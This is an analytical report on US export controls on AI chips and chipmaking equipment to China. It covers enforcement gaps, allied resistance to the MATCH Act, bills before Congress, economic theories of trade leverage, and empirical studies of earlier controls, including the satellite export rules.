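Feith says that controls on chipmaking tools may be the most important export controls. A shipment of AI chips gives China a fixed amount of compute, which loses value as better chips arrive, whereas a lithography machine helps a factory make new chips every year. With enough of these machines, China could stop depending on the United States and its allies for chips and compete for customers abroad.

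The rest of the case for withholding also depends on chipmaking tools. Chinese chipmakers will stay short of capacity only while they lack good machines, so selling them the tools would help them replace the Nvidia chips that Washington withholds. Feith's best example of a successful control is the one on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Washington has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep them out of China, and he credits this with preventing Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips on a large scale.

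Tools also give the seller a longer hold over the buyer, because they need spare parts and regular maintenance from their maker. Withdrawing that service would reduce the output of factories China has already equipped, whereas an embargo on new machines only slows their expansion. But the threat of losing service is also the kind most likely to make a buyer look for another supplier.

### Whether Washington can enforce its controls

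The most damaging evidence about enforcement comes from the hawks themselves. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, and says Chinese companies also rent controlled chips abroad. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

The US government created some of the gaps itself. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it did not formally replace the older restrictions that the rule had absorbed. As a result, Feith says, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips at home could apparently buy them through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Feith suspects that a similar gap may let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.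 BIS was also on course in 2026 to add the fewest names in a decade to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

Feith blames these failures on weak rules and a lack of effort, both of which Congress could correct. He also treats smuggling as a sign that the controls work, since nobody would take the risk for chips they didn't need. Smuggling does show that Chinese companies badly want American chips, but withholding works only if they don't get them, and controls that miss a third of a country's compute leave a large gap.

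More inspectors would not solve the whole problem, because Washington sometimes loosens controls when Beijing retaliates. In 2025 it suspended a rule that extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Feith thinks the rule was sound and that suspending it reopened an easy route around the controls. Enforcement therefore depends partly on how much retaliation the United States will tolerate, including a shortage of rare earths.

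### Whether the allies will follow

American toolmakers face competition from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon in Japan. According to the Internet Governance Project, China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times as much as a decade earlier, while the share from the United States fell from 23 to 9 per cent. The growth came mainly from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. The fall in the American share probably overstates what American companies have lost because, as Feith notes, some of them sell to China from offshore plants. But he accepts that American controls can't fully work while Dutch and Japanese suppliers keep selling.

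The proposed MATCH Act would press those governments to adopt American restrictions. If they refused, Washington could use its authority over foreign goods made with American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. The company has called the bill a terrible idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

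The Dutch government agrees with ASML. In *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026), the Dutch news site reports that the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to block the bill. Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten had promised to do "everything in their power" against it. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions with each other rather than impose them.

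Advocates can cite the Dutch agreement to withhold extreme-ultraviolet machines from China, but that was a much easier request because ASML had never delivered one there and gave up only possible future sales. The MATCH Act would threaten ASML's existing business in China, which brings in about a fifth of its revenue. The argument therefore relies more on Washington being able to force allies to follow than on their agreeing to. Washington may be able to force them, since ASML's machines contain American technology, but doing so would use up goodwill it needs for the rest of its chip policy.

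### What the lead is for

A lead in AI is useful only if the United States can do something with it. Feith's examples are mostly military. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night, and he attributes the precision of those strikes to the new use of intelligence data. He sees Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks, and expects similar developments in biology. He also fears that Beijing will use AI to watch and coerce individuals, then export the system to other governments.

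The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months in semiconductors would decide a war between the United States and China. It cites the 2026 conflict with Iran, in which the United States had better chips, planes and intelligence but could not make the Iranian government surrender or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. AI can help an attacker find and hit individual targets, but the attacker may still not get the political result it wanted.

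Amodei values a short lead for a different reason. In the 2025 essay he argued that AI systems will eventually help build better AI systems, so the first country to have such systems might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. If he is right, six months at the critical time could matter more than years of ordinary trade. If progress stays gradual, a rival six months behind will soon have much the same abilities, and the United States will have given up sales for very little. The value of withholding therefore depends heavily on how AI will develop, and the two camps disagree about that.

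Feith and Rubio both say less about how to use a lead than about how to keep it. Keeping a lead indefinitely requires controls that work for decades, through changes of government in Washington, The Hague and Tokyo. The controls don't have to last as long if the lead is temporary, but somebody has to decide how to use the time, such as by strengthening cyber defences or negotiating with Beijing from a stronger position.

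### The bills in Congress

After the administration's reversal on the H20 in 2025, people who favour strict controls had good reason to want them in law. Feith backed six bills, which he described as complementary:

| Bill | Problem it addresses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Direct chip sales to China | Limit exports of the most capable chips, make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive licences, and speed up exports to allies |
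| MATCH Act | Chipmaking tools | Press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls, with American authority over foreign goods as a fallback |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Make chipmakers use technical measures to detect and prevent diversion |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rented chips | Extend export-control law to the use of controlled chips through the cloud |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation | Identify foreign companies that copy closed American models and share the information with the developers |
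| Chip EQUIP Act | Chinese tools in American factories | Keep taxpayer-supported chip factories from relying on equipment from hostile countries |

None of them was law by 8 December 2026. Supporters want to attach several to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By then lawmakers were already trying to include three export-control measures, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). White House officials gave congressional staff their comments in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

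A scandal gave the bills new momentum. Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The affair helps explain why the bills gained support when they did, but not whether Huawei is short of factory capacity.

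On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three of them to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsor, Banks, now calls "SI Overwatch", would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Current policy already blocks Blackwell sales, so the immediate effect would be to prevent the president from offering them in talks with Beijing.

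The MATCH Act is less certain to pass. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has said it is too broad and may be delayed until 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time. Still, according to IO+, he expects enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Congress may therefore pass the chip controls first and leave the tools, which Feith considers more important, for later.

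### Where the camps agree

Few of the hawks want to withhold American technology from everyone. Feith urged Congress to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners", and thinks the administration had some good reasons to drop the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule. Scott wants American companies to lead abroad. On the other side, Huang told lawmakers in December that national security requires some limits on chip sales, and he accepts that America should get the best chips first.

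Both sides also want American technology to win the world market, but Feith argues that selling chips to China could undermine that aim. With more American chips, Chinese companies could train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both to third countries. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could rise while American cloud and model companies lost customers elsewhere.

Controls on chipmaking tools also have support on both sides, including from the America First Policy Institute. Advocates of selling have good reason to support them, because Chinese buyers depend more on Nvidia if Huawei's chips are scarce and poor. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to sell China chips a generation behind the best, and how closely Washington should check what happens to the chips it lets other countries buy.

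## Economic theory: when dependence gives leverage

Both camps assume that a supplier can turn a buyer's need into influence. Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have studied when this is true, and most start from what the buyer could do without the supplier.

### Hirschman's two effects

The economist Albert Hirschman began this line of research with *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade with its smaller neighbours to the east. He described two ways trade makes a country more powerful. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from the goods it imports, such as metals for its arms industry. The influence effect is the leverage a country gains from being able to stop trading with partners that would suffer more from the break than it would.

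Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price, but Hirschman disagreed with readers who took him to mean that its influence depended on these subsidies. Any country that gains from trade, even at ordinary prices, has something to lose if that trade stops. Its partner's influence depends on the size of the gain, and on how long and painful it would be to find another supplier or market.

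Selling chips to China gives the United States influence because it can later stop the supply (the influence effect), but it also gives China computing power now (the supply effect). Huang's side talks mostly about the influence effect, and Feith's mostly about the supply effect.

### Control over hubs

Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about networks, which often grow until a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state can use a hub to collect information from whatever passes through it (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give orders to the companies there.

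In the financial messaging case, the United States and its allies could both monitor others and exclude them, as long as they agreed. In the internet case, Washington could make American companies hand over information without asking any ally, but it lacked the institutions to demand another country's exclusion.

AI chips resemble financial messaging because a few companies make them, American law applies to those companies abroad, and the controls work poorly if the Dutch or Japanese government resists. Cloud computing is a harder case because export-control law deals mainly with goods that move, even though an American provider can see who its customers are and close their accounts. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close that gap.

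### The formula

Farrell and Newman explain who can have leverage, but not how much. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a way to measure it. In their model a dominant country, which they call the hegemon, makes a demand and threatens to cut off supply if the buyer refuses. The buyer agrees only if complying costs it no more than losing the supply would. In symbols:

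**L = V − O**

V is the buyer's gain from American supply, O is its gain from its outside option, and L is the most that Washington can ask of it. The demand could be for money, a change of policy or a security condition. Suppose a buyer gains 100 from American chips and 60 from the best alternative:

| Situation | V | O | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The buyer fears a cut-off and improves its alternative | 100 | 85 | 15 |
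| Lock-in makes the alternative less useful | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The formula for leverage doesn't include market share. A country could buy all its chips from Nvidia, but if Huawei's were nearly as good and easy to get, Washington could demand almost nothing in return for continued supply. So Krishnan's metric, the American share of the world's AI use, can rise while leverage falls. A large share also gives no leverage if buyers are sure the supply will continue whatever they do.

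The threat must also be credible, so the sender must lose less by carrying it out than it gains. Clayton and his co-authors mostly avoid this problem because the hegemon in their model threatens one small firm at a time and loses nothing noticeable by excluding it. But cutting off China would cost Nvidia billions of dollars and invite retaliation.

Many in Washington would accept that cost because they want to slow Chinese AI anyway. That makes the threat to stop selling chips believable, but it undermines the promise to keep selling them if China makes concessions. If Beijing expects to be cut off sooner or later, it has little reason to concede anything. To have leverage over China, Washington has to seem willing both to stop selling and to keep selling, which is hard. A legal ban on Blackwell sales would make it even harder.

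### How buyers protect themselves

In the model, each government sets its policy first, knowing that the hegemon will later use its threat to demand the whole gap between V and O. The country will then be left with O, however good the American product is, so its government tries to raise O.

In the simplest version of the model, every government subsidises its domestic alternative and bans the hegemon's product completely, because each purchase from abroad takes business from a domestic industry that improves as it grows. The hegemon ends up with no leverage, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme, and in their more general model governments only tend in that direction.

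Beijing's recent policy looks a lot like the simple version. It has subsidised its chip industry and told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors. Huang is probably right that Huawei's software would improve more slowly if Chinese developers stayed on CUDA, but that also gives Beijing a reason to move them off it. A government that fears coercion should want to prevent lock-in more when lock-in is more effective.

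A hegemon can gain more by committing in advance to limit its demands. Suppose the buyer in the example can raise the value of its alternative from 60 to 85 at a cost of 10. If it expects Washington to demand the full 40, it will build the alternative, because that leaves it with 75 instead of 60. Washington can then demand only 15. But if Washington can convincingly promise never to demand more than 20, the buyer keeps 80 by not building, so it doesn't build and Washington gets 20.

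This is the best theoretical support for selling widely, at least outside China. It favours reliable supply and modest conditions, such as security checks, over occasional large demands. But it is hard to make buyers believe a promise of such restraint. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful countries have done so through international organisations, by accepting rules that bind them. American chip policy has done nearly the opposite. In 2025 alone, Washington reversed itself on both the AI Diffusion Rule and H20 sales to China. A buyer in Brazil would be sensible to keep an alternative ready even if it liked the current terms.

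At first, the formula seems to favor selling over withholding. If Washington refuses to sell to the buyer in the example, the buyer has 60 instead of 100, and Washington receives nothing. If it sells and demands the full 40, the buyer is no better off than under the embargo, but Washington gains something. By this reasoning, Washington should always sell and bargain hard.

The case for withholding depends on the supply effect. A Chinese concession on, say, soybeans may cancel out China's economic gain from a shipment of H200s, but the chips can still train a model for the Chinese military. Clayton and colleagues' economic model can account for this harm, since its hegemon may care about a rival's military research as well as its own income, but they don't estimate how large it is. For Feith's side to be right, the harm must be greater than the value of anything Beijing would concede.

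Withholding chipmaking tools is different, because it lowers O and so raises American leverage over chips.

### Why a small rival matters

Leverage rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control. Clayton and colleagues work out how much the price of foreign supply rises when the dominant seller withdraws. If the seller's share is *s*, the price is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can switch suppliers more easily. They use 1.78 for financial services, where switching is hard, and 6 for goods and other services. Their formula gives these results:

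| Seller's share of foreign supply | Price multiplied by, if switching is hard (σ = 1.78) | Price multiplied by, if switching is easy (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.38 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.58 |
| 94% | 37 | 1.76 |

If a seller's share falls from 90 to 80 per cent, it still dominates the market, but where switching is hard, the price rise it can threaten shrinks by more than half. The new supplier does not gain all the leverage the old one lost. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized country with access to a supplier holding a tenth of the market can resist much of the dominant seller's pressure without becoming exposed to pressure from the smaller one.

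Sacks therefore had reason to worry about Huawei's sales to third countries. Huawei could weaken American leverage in Malaysia or Brazil just by having enough chips to be a believable second supplier, even if American companies kept most of the market. For the same reason, those governments could protect themselves fairly well from American pressure while still buying nine-tenths of their chips from American companies. This reasoning applies less well to China, which is too big for a minor supplier to serve and relies mainly on its own factories for an alternative.

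Washington can also choose whether to pressure a foreign government or its companies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, imagine the United States threatening to withhold exports from a small European country to make it abandon Huawei's technology. If Washington threatens companies one at a time, each company that drops Huawei makes Huawei's technology less useful to the rest, but no company considers that effect when it decides. A government would consider it and resist harder. But a government can also make concessions in one industry to protect another, for example by giving up Huawei's network equipment to protect an industry that needs American goods. In the model, the United States does better by pressing the government when it cares a lot about removing the rival's technology, and by pressing companies when that technology depends heavily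 on having many users.

### China's rare-earth licences

China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 are a good test of the theory, with the United States as the buyer. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2024, China supplied about 60 per cent of the mined rare earths used in magnets, 91 per cent of the refined metals and 94 per cent of the finished sintered magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *Why the rare earth bottleneck comes after the mine* (Nordqvist, 2026). New mines elsewhere therefore do little to improve a buyer's outside option unless somebody also builds refineries and magnet factories.

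China used this position in April 2025, when it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. In October it announced controls on five more elements and on processing technology. According to Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), the October rules also covered foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths. The United States then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

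The two presidents settled this round at Busan, in South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to issue general licences. In return, Washington delayed for a year a rule that would have added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries to its export blacklist, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. It also dropped the threatened 100 per cent tariff and kept some others on hold, according to Fortune (2025). Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* adds that Washington halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

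Rare earths explain only some of these American concessions. The 100 per cent tariff was a response to the October rules, so dropping it only restored the earlier position. Morrison Foerster ties the concession on the fentanyl tariff to a different Chinese concession, the suspension of retaliatory tariffs on American food. The blacklist rule is much better evidence that rare earths gave China leverage, because Washington had adopted the rule as a security measure and suspended it for a year to secure supplies of the minerals.

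Beijing also kept most of its leverage. In October 2025 Washington said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. The White House no longer made that claim after the two presidents met in May 2026, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing after Trump-Xi summit* read the change as implicitly accepting China's licensing system. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension of the October rules, but only for two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licensing requirements stayed in force throughout.

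Buyers did look for substitutes, as the theory predicts. Western governments have committed billions of dollars to alternative supplies since April 2025, according to Global Rift. One result is the largest recycling plant of its kind in the United States, in Arizona, which can process 25,000 tonnes of used components a year. *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona* (Arnoldi, 2026) reported in September that the plant was about to ship to its first customers. High prices also help, with dysprosium and terbium prices rising four- to five-fold outside China, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

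The money came quickly, but producing the magnets will take much longer. Global Rift reports that, by the International Energy Agency's count, all the production planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of world demand for rare-earth magnets in 2035. If China's share fell from 94 to 85 per cent, the formula suggests that it would lose a good deal of leverage, especially if manufacturers find it hard to switch. By then, though, Beijing would have had ten years to use that leverage.

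This partly supports both camps. Chinese pressure sent billions of dollars to China's competitors within about a year and a half, and Huang warns that American pressure will help Huawei in the same way. But the Chinese pressure also won a real concession long before those competitors could replace Chinese supply, so a supplier in a strong enough position may benefit from using it. The cases also differ because China can lose little revenue by withholding small quantities of metal that foreign factories badly need, whereas AI chips are among the most valuable things the United States sells.

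### Substitution speeds

Some researchers expect leverage to last. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, calls concentrated control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology "a durable form of economic power" that tends to entrench itself. Clayton and colleagues give reasons to expect either outcome. Scale makes a dominant supplier harder to replace, but when the supplier uses its power, buyers have a reason to pay for alternatives. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast buyers can substitute, and that speed is an assumption in the models.

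Economists find even the ordinary elasticity hard to estimate, and Clayton and colleagues borrowed theirs from studies of broad categories of trade. Those estimates don't measure how easily a Chinese developer could move from Nvidia to Huawei. The model also covers only the medium run, in which a buyer that loses its supply can shift its purchases among existing suppliers but can't build a new industry. Clayton and colleagues leave to later research how long building one takes and what happens when two hegemons threaten each other, as the United States and China did in 2025.

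The measure's categories may also be too broad. Using 2019 data, the authors estimate that American power relies heavily on financial services and that nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing. They acknowledge that such broad categories may hide China's control over particular inputs, such as rare earths. The measure could therefore miss the importance of rare earths, which were Beijing's most effective source of leverage in 2025. Similarly, an estimate of American power based on all semiconductors could miss the difference between ordinary chips and a Blackwell.

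The dispute over China depends heavily on how fast China's alternative to American chips would improve under an embargo and how fast it would improve if sales continued. Both rates have to come from evidence. In the earlier example, the buyer's alternative is worth 60. If it improves by 5 points a year under an embargo but only 2 a year while American chips stay on sale, then after five years Washington would have leverage of 15 if it had withheld the chips and 30 if it had sold them. But if Beijing's subsidies raise the alternative by 5 points a year in either case, Washington ends up with 15 both times, and by selling it has also given China five years of American computing power.

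## Studies of earlier export controls

Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI chips would have improved if the United States had kept selling freely. Economists try to get around this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how companies affected by a control changed after it began with how similar, unaffected companies changed over the same period. Most of these studies cover the Entity List and other blacklists, which restrict sales to named companies, and much of their data predates October 2022, when BIS restricted AI chips.

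### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked at American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had blacklisted. They had share prices for 156 of these suppliers from 2010 to 2022, and financial accounts for 126 from 2007 to 2022. They compared the suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

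The suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. They did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries over the next three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their share prices dropped an extra 2.5 per cent within 20 days of a listing, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

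The $130 billion is the least reliable of these figures. It is an average loss multiplied by the number of suppliers, and it reflects what investors feared over a few weeks. The main estimates for revenue and jobs also leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's share price most, which biases the sample towards companies that suffered. Crosignani and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they included those cases.

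The study found that suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, and takes this as a sign that their long-term prospects were mostly intact. It did not measure research spending, so it can't show whether lost sales in China slow American innovation.

### Whether lost sales meant less research

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looks directly at research. For the study, Andreas Schumacher sorted the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares by whether their managers had told investors that controls affected them. He then compared the two years before each control with the two years after.

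| Control | Change in research spending, affected companies | Change in research spending, unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei put on the Entity List, May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Chip and tool controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21 per cent at affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. Patent offices publish applications after 18 months, so the study had no patent figures for the 2022 controls.

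These numbers rule out a collapse in research, but they don't show that the controls were harmless. Schumacher points out that the 2022 rules applied to the companies that were about to gain most from the AI boom. Without the rules, their research might have grown by more than 68 per cent. He used the index as it stood in September 2024, so his data would omit any company that had shrunk enough to drop out.

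The two studies seem to conflict because they cover different conditions. The suppliers in the New York Fed study lost Chinese customers and couldn't replace them. After 2022, makers of AI chips had more orders than they could fill, so they sold the chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy to other customers. The same can happen with chipmaking tools. In July 2024, ASML's chief financial officer told analysts that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for silicon wafers, regardless of which country makes them.

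The harm to American research should grow if the shortage of AI chips ends. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. In that model, South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain $62 billion in sales, and mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion. But the estimate covers the whole semiconductor industry, and the allied companies have few AI chips to offer in place of Nvidia's.

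### Designing out American parts

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch say Chinese buyers can respond to controls by designing out American parts or designing around them. A company designs out a part by buying the equivalent elsewhere. It designs around the part by developing something that makes it unnecessary, such as advanced packaging, which joins several weaker chips into a stronger unit. In a companion report on chipmaking tools, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American machines, and that Chinese, Japanese and European toolmakers are getting the business. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that sells heavily to China, helped pay for both reports.

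Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, disagrees. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS report funded by the RAND Corporation, he examined the accounts of the largest toolmakers. Chinese toolmakers had grown very quickly both before and after the controls, but in 2023 they still supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three biggest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere.

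Those sales are weaker evidence than they seem. Allen thinks Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls, and customers planning to switch suppliers would also stockpile. The Internet Governance Project's more recent figure, a 35 per cent domestic share in 2025, suggests that designing out has sped up since Allen's data ended, unless the two sources count differently.

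He also found that American toolmakers had moved production abroad. The ratio of their sales in China to the value of such machines shipped there from the United States rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 3.1 in 2024. Some of the apparent loss of American business is therefore a loss of American factory work, while American companies still receive the revenue.

One of Allen's examples poses a problem for both sides of the debate. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full time to removing American technology from YMTC's supply chain. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, but it had seen Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips in 2018. If the fear of controls is enough to make a buyer leave, Washington can lose influence by threatening controls it never imposes. But resuming sales won't win that buyer back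 for long.

### What happened to the Chinese companies

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 companies on the Entity List between 2012 and 2024 and compared them with similar Chinese companies. Listing cut revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent on average, and the losses grew over five years. The study found no clear effect on solvency, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only companies that reported at least three years of accounts after listing. The average company had about 640 employees before it was listed, so the results may not apply to much larger companies such as Huawei.

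Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers stayed about the same. Together with the fall in revenue, this suggests that the replacements were often worse or more expensive.

Studies disagree about whether controls make Chinese companies do more research. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the researchers could compare Chinese importers of the restricted goods with importers of the dropped ones. From 2007 to 2013, companies that had relied on restricted goods on average spent 49 per cent more on research, and applied for 41 per cent more patents,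 than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by more than half, so they did not simply switch to European or Japanese sellers.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also more than quadrupled their related patent applications, but the increase was only 0.07 applications per company per year. The rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely. Chinese state funding could also explain the results. In 2006 Beijing had begun a long-term plan for technological self-sufficiency, and it may have funded the same technologies that Washington restricted a year later. But the increase came mostly from private companies, which probably had less access to state funds.

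*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for the Entity List. It matched 182 blacklisted companies with similar ones, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021, and found that listing reduced the number and quality of patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. This may partly explain why the study of the 2007 rule reached a different result, since that rule restricted goods but did less to break up research partnerships. Companies that already had more patents also lost less, which suggests that controls harm the strongest Chinese developers least.

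Studies of the Entity List's effect on research spending are also mixed. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more research and more patents among companies on the Chinese stock market between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after companies were added to the Entity List, partly because of government subsidies.

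Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. Albertson and colleagues estimate that revenue falls by 35 per cent in the first year. If a company lost that much revenue and kept its research spending the same, its intensity would rise by more than half. A 17 per cent rise could therefore occur even if the company cut its research spending.

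The evidence on the AI chip controls themselves is more recent and less conclusive. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

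Open models were spreading quickly in China anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the controls were responsible. If the controls did contribute, they strengthened China in open-weight models, where the United States has little power to cut off anyone's access.

### Commercial satellites

The Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* cites communications satellites as the most notable earlier case of designing out American parts. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate. Congress concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles, and from March 1999 it put commercial satellites under the arms-export rules (ITAR). Exports then needed a State Department licence, even when the customer was an ally. European satellites containing controlled American parts also needed American permission.

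By the most widely quoted figures, American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 73 per cent in 1995 to about 25 per cent in 2005, though other counts put the later share nearer half. Customers order only about two dozen large satellites in a typical year, so the measured decline depends heavily on the years compared.

The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no controlled American parts. China could buy them and launch them on its own rockets, as it did with Chinasat 6B in 2007. The product line ended around 2013, after a dispute over whether some of its American components were controlled.

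American manufacturers blamed the rules for their decline, citing slow licences and customers who wanted to avoid them. But the telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut demand just after the rules changed, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Thales sold only a handful of ITAR-free satellites, too few to account for most of the fall. In 2014, Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, but kept the ban on exports to China. The change didn't settle whether the earlier rules had caused the decline, because the market soon shifted to large constellations such as Starlink, whose satellites SpaceX builds for itself.

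The rules held back China's launch business, since almost every Western satellite contained American parts, but they did not stop its satellite programme. China developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela with launch included. Nigeria's satellite failed in 2008, about a year and a half after launch, but China built a replacement and kept exporting.

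AI chips differ from satellites in ways that favour the United States. European companies could already build a competitive satellite in 1999, whereas no allied company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips. AI chip makers have also had more orders than they could fill, unlike satellite makers, who were short of customers. The satellite rules hampered every foreign buyer, while the chip controls fall mainly on China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licensing, would have come closer to repeating the satellite experience.

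Chipmaking tools are a better comparison. Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones, and the United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain American parts, which gives those companies a reason to remove the parts. The Hinrich Foundation thought that no country could make chips or tools without American technology in the short run, but warned that the short run in semiconductors is only a few years.

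## Estimates of what chip sales add to China's computing power

The studies of earlier controls measured revenue, patents and research budgets, but the dispute over AI chips is about computing power, which analysts have to estimate. They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance, then total the results separately for American and Chinese designs. Next, they decide how many of the American chips reach China and compare the two countries' computing power.

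The inputs to these estimates are less reliable than the method. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not how many AI chips it sells, so analysts often divide revenue by an assumed price. They estimate Huawei's chip production mostly from its suppliers' factory capacity. They also have to choose whether to count every chip a country has or only the new chips it gets in a year.

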